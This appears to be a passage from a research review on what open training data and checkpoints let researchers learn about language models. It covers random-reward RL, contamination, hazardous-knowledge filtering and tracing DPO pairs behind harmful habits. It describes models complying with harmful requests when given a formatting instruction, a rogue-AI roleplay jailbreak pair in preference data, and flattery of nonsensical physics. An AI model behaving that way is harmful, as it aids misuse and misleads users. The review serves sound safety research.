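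The team then generated new arithmetic problems of 5 and 10 steps, which no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, while random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable gain. Wu and colleagues concluded that random rewards had only prompted Qwen to retrieve memorised answers. However, the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in other ways that weaken the comparison. They are pure calculation, with long decimal answers, and the team had to replace the usual right-or-wrong reward with a graded one.

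Part of the gain may not have come from learning mathematics. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse on questions in the official chat format, and that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gains mostly brought it back to its score without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that such papers compared their results with baselines that were too low. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the original study, an irrelevant prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, with no training.

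#### How could a random reward teach anything?

The usual algorithm for this training, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each problem. It raises the probability of tokens in answers with above-average rewards and lowers the probability of tokens in the rest. If the rewards are random, these changes should cancel out over time.

The algorithm also limits, or *clips*, how far one update can move a token's probability, typically to within 20% of its old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 can move only between 0.4 and 0.6. A token at 0.85 has an upper limit of $0.85 \times 1.2 = 1.02$, which has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 1. Clipping could therefore make likely tokens even more likely, even when the rewards carry no information. In their revised version of February 2026, Shao and colleagues give this bias as the main explanation and treat code reasoning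 as one habit it amplifies. Wu and colleagues accept this mechanism but think it amplifies memorised answers.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagree with both accounts. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and switching it off often improved the results. They calculated that the correction from clipping was at least 17 times smaller than the ordinary training signal. Their explanation is that strong models lose less from random rewards. If $n$ of a group of $G$ answers are correct, the average loss of useful signal is

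$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}.$$

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. This accounts well for the finding that stronger models' scores fluctuate less during training. It is less clear why those scores should rise, because random rewards on average favour neither correct nor incorrect answers, however strong the model is.

Chen and colleagues argue that contamination wasn't responsible because a Llama model also improved with random rewards. A developer had trained this model on the outputs of a stronger one, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both the original Llama and the stronger model show signs of contamination on MATH-500. The result shows that the effect isn't unique to Qwen, but it can't rule out leaked questions. Their better argument is that a smaller Qwen-Math model, which may also be contaminated, improved less.

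Yan, Li and colleagues (January 2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, traced a circuit inside the model in which layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a memorised solution and later layers adapt to it. As training with spurious rewards continued, the model became better at predicting the answers but worse at predicting the questions, as one would expect if it were bypassing the reasoning.

#### What open checkpoints added

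A later study, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), complicated the contamination account. It used OLMo 2, whose data and checkpoints are public, and trained checkpoints from different stages on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards barely helped checkpoints from early in pretraining. For checkpoints from later in pretraining, correct rewards worked, but random rewards still had little effect. Once midtraining had begun, random rewards could also produce large gains.

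They also trained two checkpoints on exactly the same answers, with the same random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining and the other from 5 billion tokens into midtraining. When the midtraining checkpoint had written the answers, the earlier checkpoint gained an average of 2.9 points over 16 runs and the later one gained 13.7. Results varied widely between runs. In one run the later checkpoint went from 13.5% to 80.0%, though the average gain in that group of runs was only 4.5 points.

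Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still asked the model to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the prompt contained only random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

These problems were newly generated, so the model can't have been recalling their answers. Contamination therefore doesn't fully explain gains from random rewards. But OLMo 2's task-focused midtraining data may contain many problems of the same type, in which case this would be shallow generalisation. Anyone can check by searching the data, which isn't possible with Qwen.

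*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the field, considers the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. There is strong evidence that Qwen2.5's training data included many MATH-500 questions, but researchers still dispute how much of the gain came from recalling them, and by what mechanism. Most likely, random rewards can bring out whatever a model is already close to doing, which for Qwen on MATH-500 included recalling answers. A proper test would compare the gains on leaked and unleaked questions, but outsiders can only guess which are which because Qwen's training data is private.

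Olmo 3 is a better starting point for such experiments. Its developers removed the benchmark questions they detected in the midtraining data and released versions of the model for reinforcement learning experiments. If random rewards raised the score of one of these models, researchers could search its training data for the questions it had begun to answer correctly. The filtering protects better against exact copies than against paraphrases, as the Arb Research study showed. Clean data alone would also not prevent gains from random rewards, given the OLMo 2 results on new problems.

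### Can a test detect training text without the corpus?

Wu and colleagues' method of cutting questions short is a *membership test*, a way to infer from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. Most such tests rely on the model's *perplexity* on the text, according to *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024). Perplexity is $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the average loss per token, so it is low when the model predicts the text well.

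A model can predict a text well without having seen it. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama the first 80% of each AIME 2025 question, which was newer than either model's training data. Qwen completed 5 of the 30 questions exactly and Llama completed 3, because the end of a mathematics question is sometimes easy to guess from the rest. Neither model completed any when given 60%, which makes the 60% version a more convincing test of whether a model has seen a question.

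Researchers can measure a membership test's error rates only on texts they already know to be in or out of the training data. Suppose a test flags 80% of the texts that were in the data and 20% of those that weren't. If 100 of 1,000 candidate texts were in the data, the test would flag 80 of them, along with 180 of the other 900. Fewer than a third of the flagged texts would have been in the training data. If the corpus is private, researchers outside the company can't measure either rate, so they can't tell how far to trust a positive result.

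Texts published after a model's release cannot have been in its training data, but they also differ from the training texts in date and subject, and a test might be detecting that difference. With Pythia, researchers can compare texts of the same age and type that were and were not in its training data.

Even an accurate membership test would miss much of the contamination that matters. Spiesberger and colleagues note that these tests typically depend on matching strings and are unlikely to detect the effect of paraphrased copies, so they preferred to search an open corpus.

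### How often a fact occurs

Whether a text was in the corpus is a crude measure, because repetition also matters. By 2022, researchers had shown that how often a document occurs in the training data affects how well a model memorises it. In 2023, Pythia's developers reported a link between how often terms appeared in the training data and the accuracy of their larger models.

Studies on newer models suggest a weaker link between training data and test scores. In the Olmo 3 study of drug names, the correlation with frequency was weak, and the GSM8K leak didn't raise that model's score. A model that scores well on common facts may still be partly reciting, so a researcher who wants to test for a general method should include questions about rare terms and report those results separately. Identifying rare terms requires term counts from the corpus the model was trained on.

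### When does a model's knowledge stop?

Developers often state a cutoff date for a model's training data. Users may assume that the model's knowledge is current up to that date. Cheng and colleagues tested this assumption on models from 2024 and earlier. They defined a model's *effective cutoff* for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version of that source that the model fits best.

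They took about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. For each month they measured a model's average perplexity on the opening 512 tokens, leaving out the most extreme 2.5% of values at each end. They then rescaled the averages so that different models' curves could be compared:

$$r_m = \frac{P_m - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}},$$

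where $P_m$ is the average perplexity for month $m$, and $P_{\min}$ and $P_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest of the monthly averages. The month with $r_m = 0$ is the effective cutoff, though the low point is often broad enough that a range of dates would be more accurate.

Pythia and two other models trained on the Pile best fitted Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. The RedPajama models best fitted versions from 2019, even though their training data included a copy from March 2023.

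The method needs only the model's token probabilities, but the team needed the training data to explain the mismatch. They indexed nearly 4 trillion tokens from several training corpora and searched them for old versions of the same articles. They found two causes. New snapshots of Common Crawl contain a good deal of old text, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other websites. Programs that delete duplicates also often miss copies that differ slightly, so several old versions of an article can remain alongside the current one. A model trained on one recent version and many old ones may well fit the old ones better.

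The search also explained why FalconRW had an effective cutoff for Wikipedia of around January 2020, even though its developers had excluded Wikipedia's own site from the training data. The articles had reached the corpus through other sites.

Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) warns that a model might repeat outdated facts as if they were current, which is dangerous in a field such as medicine. This warning goes a little further than the experiment, which measured how familiar each version of a text was to the models but did not ask them questions. A model could find an old article more familiar and still give the newer fact when asked. The researchers also applied their method to some closed models but, as Marone told Ai2, couldn't verify those findings as they could for OLMo.

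## What can be learned by changing the data or code and training again?

Searching a corpus can show that a model does better on subjects that appear often in its training data, but something else about those subjects might explain the difference. To test whether the data is the cause, researchers can train the model again with only one thing changed and compare the two versions. This method, controlled retraining, is the strongest test of cause and effect available. It doesn't depend on the approximations behind influence scores or on making a trained model unlearn something.

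### What an outsider needs

To retrain a model with changed data or code, an outside researcher needs the training corpus and the proportions of its parts, the tokenizer, and the training code with its settings. Having the order of the data and the starting weights also helps, because the changed model then differs from the unchanged one in fewer other ways. The original model can serve as the unchanged one, so the researcher has to train only one model instead of two.

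| Design | How it works | What it needs besides the corpus and code | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Train the whole model with the change | The original model, or a second run to compare with | Expensive at full size |
| Branching | Continue from a checkpoint, with and without the change | The checkpoint, and ideally the optimizer state and data order | Can't remove what the model learned before the checkpoint |
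| Small-scale | Train small models of each version, and assume large ones would differ in the same way | Nothing more | The assumption may be wrong |

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, reduced the compute needed per experiment by running ten experiments in a single training run. They retrained OLMo 2 1B from scratch on 210 billion tokens, altered 1.8% of them, and compared the result with Ai2's original model. Test questions inserted 4 times inflated the model's score by about 1 percentage point, and questions inserted 144 times inflated it by 19. They assumed that the ten changes don't affect one another, checked this by branching new training runs from checkpoints, and found the interactions negligible.

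In another of the ten experiments, the model completed 74.4% of a set of passages word for word, though none had appeared verbatim in its training data. An exact completion doesn't prove that the exact text was in the training data, as with the AIME 2025 questions that Qwen completed.

### Adding a rare task

Large models can do things that small ones can't, even when both are trained on the same text. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether small models fail because common tasks crowd out rare ones.

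They began with a simplified network that learns several tasks but has room for only $N$ features. The value of keeping a feature is

$$u = \pi\lambda,$$

where $\pi$ is the share of training examples that belong to the feature's task and $\lambda$ is how much the feature helps with that task. The best the network can do is keep the $N$ features with the highest values of $u$.

Suppose one task makes up 95% of the examples and another 5%, and that each task has features with $\lambda = 1, \tfrac14, \tfrac19, \tfrac1{16}$ and so on. Weighted by task frequency, the common task's first four features have values of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the rare task's best feature has a value of 0.05. A network with room for four features will use them all for the common task, however long it trains, even though it could learn the rare task if it trained on that task alone. A network with room for five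 will also start to learn the rare task.

To test this in language models, the team trained OLMo models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion weights on up to 210 billion tokens. They mixed in examples of two artificial tasks that ordinary text is unlikely to contain. Each example consisted of two tokens from a set of 100, followed by a one-token answer. In the comparison task, the 100 tokens had a hidden order, and the answer depended on which of the two came first in that order. The other task was modular addition, in which totals wrap around as hours do on a clock. For each task, the team used half of the 10,000 possible pairs for training and the other half for testing, so a model could pass the test only by learning the rule.

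The runs differed only in how often the examples appeared, from about 1,000 in every batch to one in every ten batches. Larger models learned much rarer tasks than smaller ones did. On modular addition, only the larger models trained at the higher frequencies went from memorising examples to applying the rule to new pairs.

The team then kept the total number of examples the same and changed only the spacing. A model got either one example of the comparison task in every batch, or 10, 20, 50 or 100 examples at once, followed by a gap of the same number of batches. Longer gaps led to worse performance, which suggests that models were forgetting the task between examples.

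Measurements of the gradients help explain the forgetting. For the neurons most involved in the comparison task, the researchers compared the gradient from all the other text with the direction that would improve performance on the task. In the 1-billion-weight model the two were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity below 0.0001. In the 20-million-weight model the average was 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch. Ordinary text therefore kept changing the neurons that the small model needed for the rare task, and probably erased what it had just learned.

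When a finished small model fails at a task, the failure doesn't show whether the model never saw the task in training or saw it and forgot. Examining the corpus may not settle this either, because a natural task occurs in too many wordings to count. Huang and colleagues could separate the two explanations because they had put the task in the training data themselves. They acknowledge that they did not test larger models or much longer training, and that other explanations for why larger models do better may also be correct. Their tasks, which were three tokens long, are also very different from most of what people ask models to do.

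### Leaving out a subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would lack hazardous biological knowledge if its developers kept text about it out of training, and whether the gap would last. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One used the unfiltered data. For another, a strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A weaker version of the filtering applied the same rule in pretraining, but in the final stage a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless.

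The team measured knowledge with exam questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous information but are not dangerous themselves. A model could score 46% on the original set by always choosing the longest answer, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tested each answer without showing the model the alternatives.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weaker filter |
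|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazard-related biology, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |

When the answers were scored separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Filtering also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the relevant kind of text, whereas earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, typically failed within a few hundred steps. However, the filtered models could still use that kind of information when a prompt supplied it.

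Fine-tuning can't always show whether an ordinary finished model lacked a piece of knowledge or withheld it, because the fine-tuning may have taught it the right answer. O'Brien and colleagues knew what they had removed from the training data and had a matching model trained with that material included. They released both kinds of model, so other researchers can compare how a model works internally when it never learned a subject and when it learned to suppress it.

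The result may not apply to every unwanted behaviour. Other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that occur in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without specialised knowledge. This seems plausible, but they did not test it directly.

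Removing text also changes the rest of the mixture. If the developers remove 8.42% of the corpus and train on the same number of tokens as before, the amount of all the remaining text rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.0842} \approx 1.09.$$

When researchers filter a subject out of the training data, they must either train on less text or replace what they removed, so the subject is not the only thing that changes. O'Brien and colleagues kept the token count the same and replaced some of the removed documents with harmless ones that used similar terms, so that the share of scientific text would stay similar. Side effects may remain even so. A filtered model scored 7 points higher on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a story, and nobody would expect a biology filter to cause that. The replacement documents may have helped, or the runs may have differed by chance, and one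 model per filter isn't enough to tell. Training another model on a copy of the corpus with the same number of random documents removed would help separate the effect of losing a subject from the effect of losing text.

### Blocking a structure while it forms

Researchers who have the training code can also change how a model learns without changing the data. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues did this with BERT, an older language model that fills in hidden words. During training, some of BERT's attention heads begin to focus on grammatically related words. In "builds ugly nests", for example, one head may link "nests" to "ugly" and another to "builds". This structure appeared abruptly between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps into training, and BERT got better at difficult grammar soon afterwards.

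To test whether the improvement depended on the structure, the team added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma_{ij}.$$

Here $L_{\text{words}}$ is the ordinary loss for filling in words, the sum covers pairs of grammatically related words, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the strongest attention between words $i$ and $j$ in any head. A positive $\lambda$ penalises the structure and a negative one rewards it. They trained each version with three random seeds. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps.

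| Version | Loss (lower is better) | Grammar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppression made the model worse overall, but the version with the structure promoted had an even higher loss and kept its normal grammar score. This makes it less likely that the suppressed model's grammar suffered only as part of the general damage. Brief early suppression improved the loss slightly, perhaps because it gave the model time to learn other useful strategies first, but this advantage faded in longer runs.

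Chen and colleagues showed that blocking the structure during training held back the ability, though they note that the model eventually found other ways to handle some of the grammar. Switching off the same heads in a finished model could not have shown this, because other parts of the network may have come to rely on a structure left over from early training. Removing it would then do damage even if the ability never needed it to develop. Comparing finished models wouldn't have helped either, because the strength of the structure did not correlate with the models' performance across seeds.

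Models can get around this kind of intervention. A later paper, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), describes models trained with a penalty on the attention pattern that identifies induction heads. Some still learned to continue repeated random sequences by reading the information from a neighbouring position. The researchers also reset the weights of induction heads during training, and the models grew more of them than they would have otherwise. When they reset the matching optimizer state as well, training stalled, so a missing optimizer state could distort an experiment that branches from a checkpoint. If an ability survives when researchers suppress a structure, they need to check whether the model has rebuilt the same mechanism in a form their measure doesn't detect.

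### Can small runs predict the best corpus for a large model?

Since large training runs are expensive, developers often train small models on several candidate corpora, then train the large model on the corpus that gave the best results. They rarely find out whether they chose well, because they train the large model on only one corpus. Comparing existing large models doesn't help much, since these differ in their design and training settings as well as their data.

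*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights, and 3 random seeds. Some of the corpora differed only in one choice, such as whether they included computer code or how strictly a filter selected web pages. Models of every size were trained on about 100 tokens per weight, though the second and third runs of the smaller models stopped early.

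For each of the 300 possible pairs of the 25 corpora, the team checked whether the small models' results predicted which corpus was better at 1 billion weights, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests. Results from models with 150 million weights were right for about 80% of pairs (and so wrong for about 60 of the 300), compared with 50% for guessing. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a model with 15% of the weights and 15% of the tokens needs about 2% as much ($0.15^2 = 0.0225$).

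None of the eight curve-fitting methods the team tried beat a simple ranking at one size for the same amount of computation. These methods fit a curve to results from several sizes and extend it to larger ones, which should in theory work better because it can allow for a corpus that starts behind and later overtakes another. The trends for two corpora often appeared to cross, but random variation made it hard to tell which crossings were real.

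The reliability of the predictions also depended on the test. The researchers could use very small models to predict which corpus would be better for an easy science exam, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were hardly better than chance until the models were nearly full size. Small models get almost every programming problem wrong, so their accuracy is little help in judging which corpus is better for code. When the researchers instead used the probability that a small model gave to the correct solution, the accuracy of their predictions for programming tests rose from near chance to about 80%. The same change did not help them predict accuracy in mathematics.

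Comparing corpora with all the settings fixed can itself be misleading. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports that a small change in the size of the updates can reverse which of two corpora produces the better small model. An experiment with fixed settings finds the corpus that works best under those settings, but a developer will tune the large model and wants the corpus that works best after tuning. Tuning the settings separately for each corpus would be fairer, but it takes many more runs.

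It is also uncertain whether the 80% figure would hold for a jump from 1 billion weights to the size of a modern commercial model. Huang and colleagues' results suggest one way it could fail. If a small model can't learn a rare task at all, a corpus with more examples of that task may look no better in small runs, even though a large model would benefit from it.

### The same recipe on different hardware

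An outsider who trains a model with the original developer's data, code, settings and seed will usually still get different weights. Computers round numbers after each calculation, so the order of a sum can affect the result. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

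Graphics chips split long sums among thousands of parallel processes, and different chips split them differently, which changes the order of addition. *Hawkeye* (2026) distinguishes this effect of ordering, which depends on the software, from differences in how the chips themselves do arithmetic. Each discrepancy is tiny, but discrepancies can accumulate because every training step starts from the result of the last. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) describes 1,000 training runs of a small network on one type of chip, in which a single operation could add numbers in varying order. All 1,000 ended with different weights. Forcing a fixed order eliminated the differences but more than doubled training time.

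Such controls have limits. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) says a researcher can make training repeatable on one platform with one software release, but generally can't guarantee identical results on another type of chip or a later version of the software. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), models trained on different chips can have similar overall accuracy and still give very different individual answers. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) retrained a 1-billion-weight DataDecide model twice with the same starting weights, seed, data and code. The new models behaved barely more like the original than a model trained with a different seed did.

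Controlled retraining can still work if researchers treat this variation as noise and measure it. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and researchers train $n$ models of each version, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

In the DataDecide models with 1 billion weights, $\sigma$ was as high as 2 percentage points for some corpora. At that level, the difference between two versions would have a standard error of 2.8 points with one run of each, and 1.6 with three. If the models in *Deep Ignorance* varied by a similar amount, the strong filter's 1.7-point drop on MMLU could easily be chance, while the 11.9-point drop on the biology questions with separately scored answers almost certainly is not. When an outsider uses a developer's released model as the unchanged version, a large effect would be distinguishable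 from the effect of different hardware, but to detect a small one the outsider would need to retrain the unchanged version too.

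## What does access to post-training data add?

Post-training shapes much of how a model answers, including whether it refuses dangerous requests, flatters the user or overuses bold text. It also uses far less data than pretraining. Researchers who have that data can look for the examples behind an unwanted behavior, remove them and retrain the model with a small fraction of the compute needed to repeat pretraining. How well this works seems to depend on the behavior and on which stage of training produced it.

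### How one pair of answers changes a model

Ai2 tuned both OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 on preference data with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023. Each training example has a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. Let $r(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ under the current weights, divided by its probability before DPO began. The loss for one example is

$$L = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\log r(y^+) - \log r(y^-)]\bigr).$$

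The probabilities from before DPO stay fixed, so $r(y)$ measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since DPO began. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A larger value of the constant $\beta$ makes the loss level off after a smaller change, which keeps the model closer to where it started.

Suppose the prompt asks whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The chosen answer is "No, it is far too narrow", with "No" in bold, and the rejected answer is "Yes, astronauts often see it". At the start $r$ is 1 for both answers, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. If training then makes the chosen answer 1.5 times as likely as before and the rejected answer half as likely, the bracket becomes $\log(1.5/0.5) = \log 3$. With $\beta = 1$, $\sigma(\log 3) = 0.75$ and the loss falls to 0.29. The gradient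 is scaled by $1 - \sigma$, which has halved from 0.5 to 0.25.

The loss depends only on the ratio of $r(y^+)$ to $r(y^-)$, so it would be just as low if the chosen answer had fallen to 0.75 times its old probability and the rejected answer to 0.25 times its own.

The formula does not depend on why one answer is better. The chosen answer here is correct and contains bold text, and the update makes both properties more likely. If chosen answers across the dataset use bold more often than rejected ones, the model will probably learn to use more bold. Researchers can observe this habit with only the finished weights, but they need the pairs to count how often the chosen answer had more bold than the rejected one.

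### Tracing a harmful habit in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, used OLMo 2's preference data to trace a fault that no one had deliberately introduced. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model still refused most harmful requests, but it sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". The version from just before DPO almost never complied with such requests.

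To find the pairs responsible, they represented each one as a direction in the model's activations. Let $\bar a(x, y)$ be the average activations at one layer, over the tokens of answer $y$, in the model before DPO. The direction for a pair is

$$v_{\text{pair}} = \bar a(x, y^+) - \bar a(x, y^-).$$

They calculated a direction for the harmful habit in the same way, by subtracting the activations for a harmless answer from those for a harmful one and averaging over 150 prompts. They then ranked all 378,341 pairs by the cosine similarity between each pair's direction and the habit's. A pair near the top should push the model towards the habit. As a check, they added the habit's direction to the activations of the pre-DPO model. It began to comply with up to 29% of harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, but its answers to the same requests without the instruction hardly changed.

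In most of the top-ranked pairs, the request was harmful, the chosen answer complied and the rejected answer refused. Ai2 had collected answers from 20 language models and used GPT-4o to grade them, and for these prompts GPT-4o gave higher grades to answers that complied.

Xiao and Aranguri then either removed 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the dataset, or swapped the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs, and repeated DPO from the same starting checkpoint. With the original data, the model gave a harmful answer 7.63% of the time on 120 test prompts. The table gives the rate after each change.

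| How they picked the 30,000 pairs | After removing them | After swapping them |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.67% | 4.96% |
| By gradients, with a relative of influence functions | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| By a language model's toxicity ratings | 3.61% | 3.73% |
| By activation direction | 2.86% | 1.66% |

This is strong evidence that the high-ranking pairs helped cause the habit. Swapping looks better than removal, but some of its benefit comes from weakening DPO in general, since swapping random pairs also cut the rate by about a third. Swapping also lowered the model's GSM8K score from 72.5% to 68.2%, while removal did not lower it.

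The comparison between ranking methods is less certain. When Xiao and Aranguri removed only 3,000 pairs, the toxicity ratings and the gradient method both beat the activation method. Removing 12,000 random pairs left the rate at 8.18%, higher than after removing 3,000 or 30,000, so results seem to vary by about a percentage point between training runs. The published error margins cover variation between prompts, not between runs. The activation method's clearest advantage is price, since ranking the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the language model.

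They also asked which of the 20 source models had written the suspicious answers. Removing every pair linked to the four most over-represented models lowered the rate to 2.33%, or to 1.17% when they picked the four with a variant of the ranking method. A developer could use this finding when building the next dataset. An outsider could not have reached it without the pairs and a record of which model wrote each answer.

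### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Xiao and Aranguri could see what DPO had changed only after a model had gone through it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the changes from the data before running DPO. Most of their work used Dolci, Olmo 3's post-training data, which includes about 260,000 preference pairs for the Instruct models.

They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's examples of good answers, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the resulting model's activations. Passing each preference pair through the model and the autoencoder showed which features were active on the chosen answer and which on the rejected one. The autoencoder had about 65,000 features, many of them very narrow, so the team grouped features that tend to be active together. For pair $i$ and a group of features $R$, the score is

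$$u_{i,R} = \frac{(\text{features in } R \text{ present in } y_i^+) - (\text{features in } R \text{ present in } y_i^-)}{\text{number of features in } R},$$

where a feature counts as present if it is active on more than 1% of the answer's tokens.

Suppose a group has four features that respond to refusal language. If the rejected answer refuses and activates three of them, while the chosen answer complies and activates none, the score is $-0.75$. One such pair means little, so the team sorted the pairs into 512 clusters by content and compared the average score inside each cluster with the average outside it. If pairs about buying drugs averaged $-0.50$ and the rest averaged $0.05$, the difference would be $-0.55$, and one would predict that DPO makes the model refuse such requests less often.

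Comparing with the rest of the dataset matters because chosen answers may be longer, which would make nearly every feature appear in them more often. The team also formed the clusters without using information about which answer was chosen, since that would have grouped pairs by the difference they wanted to test. They kept only differences that pointed the same way in both halves of the data.

#### What the R² of 0.9 is measured against

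Bhalla and colleagues tested the predictions by having the model answer prompts from Dolci before and after running DPO. They measured how much each group of features changed in the model's own answers and compared that with the change predicted from the pairs. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation between groups ($R^2 = 0.9$). A second version of the method, which makes separate predictions for particular kinds of prompt, had an $R^2$ of 0.58. Many of those kinds make up only about 0.1% of the data, so their effects are easy to miss.

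Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the announcement that accompanied the paper, describes the 0.9 as a match with "what the model actually learns", which is a broader claim than the test supports. The model was a Llama model trained on Olmo's data, the prompts came from the same dataset, and the same autoencoder produced both the predictions and the measurements. A behaviour that the autoencoder's features don't capture could change a lot without affecting the score. Some agreement is also expected, because DPO directly trains a model to favour what appears in chosen answers over what appears in rejected ones. The figure shows that broad shifts are predictable, but not that the method will correctly predict nine out of ten new behaviours.

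Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result. It is building the method into Silico, its platform for designing models, and used the announcement to invite people who train models to sign up for early access. Aranguri, who works at Goodfire, contributed to both this study and the one on OLMo 2, so the two are not fully independent. But the data is public, so anyone can check the pairs.

#### Less refusal, and some unexpected fan fiction

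The method's most serious finding was that Dolci contained pairs that rewarded compliance with harmful requests. In one, the model is asked to play a rogue AI in a fictional world without ethics and to find someone who can supply a certain substance. The chosen answer complies and the rejected answer refuses.

Results on standard safety tests matched the prediction. After DPO, Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3.1 32B and the Llama 3.1 8B model refused fewer harmful requests, as did a 70-billion-weight Llama trained on Tülu 3's preference data. But the models also refused fewer harmless requests, including ones that only sound dangerous. DPO may therefore have made them less likely to refuse in general, which is partly an improvement.

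Some of the other findings would have been hard to anticipate. In one cluster, prompts asked for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and nearby fish die of the smell. The chosen answers described the scene in detail and the rejected ones politely declined. After DPO, the model readily wrote such scenes. In another cluster, the chosen answers praised users who proposed nonsensical physics. The resulting behavior barely showed up in general tests of flattery because it was confined to one kind of prompt.

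#### Testing repairs

Removing pairs is one way to stop a model from learning something unwanted. Another is *reward shaping*, which leaves the pairs in place but changes how much the model learns from them. If $\Delta_\theta$ stands for the bracket in the DPO loss, the new loss is in effect

$$L' = -\log \sigma(\beta\,\Delta_\theta + \lambda\,\Delta s),$$

where $\Delta s$ measures how much more strongly the chosen answer shows the unwanted property, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. In the example of the Great Wall, suppose that the bold text makes the second term $\log 9$. At the start of training $\sigma$ is then 0.9 instead of 0.5, and the push on the weights falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The model learns little from a pair whose preference the unwanted property already explains. The answer's accuracy gets a weaker push too, so the method relies on other pairs to teach that.

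Bhalla and colleagues also tried prompting the model during training to show the unwanted behaviour, so that it would be less likely to show that behaviour without the prompt. In another method, they induced the behaviour by changing the model's activations during training.

The researchers began with a case where they knew the cause. They rewrote about 5% of the post-training examples to mention goblins, and the trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers. All the repairs substantially reduced how often it did so.

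On real data, reward shaping was the most consistent method for restoring refusals of harmful requests. It kept much of DPO's improvement in general ability, and with a larger $\lambda$ it could strengthen refusal beyond what training on the data would have produced. The special prompt gave no consistent benefit for refusals. Formatting habits were harder to isolate, because targeting one, such as bold text, usually reduced others, such as tables and emoji, as well.

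The repairs mostly failed on behaviours tied to one kind of prompt. The team tried them on the fan fiction, the flattery about physics, recognising which benchmark a question came from, and inventing web links in answers on sensitive topics. All four behaviours declined on average, but only the fall in invented links was statistically reliable. The fan fiction persisted even after the team removed the matching pairs. They found a much larger cluster of the same material in the earlier fine-tuning data.

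### How Olmo's values change from stage to stage

With checkpoints from each stage, researchers can see where such changes happen. Researchers have tested the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 Instruct model after pretraining, two rounds of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Each of the test's roughly 44,000 questions sets two values from a list of 265 against each other without naming them. A language model judges which value the answer favours, and the researchers use these judgments to rank the values at each stage, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results.

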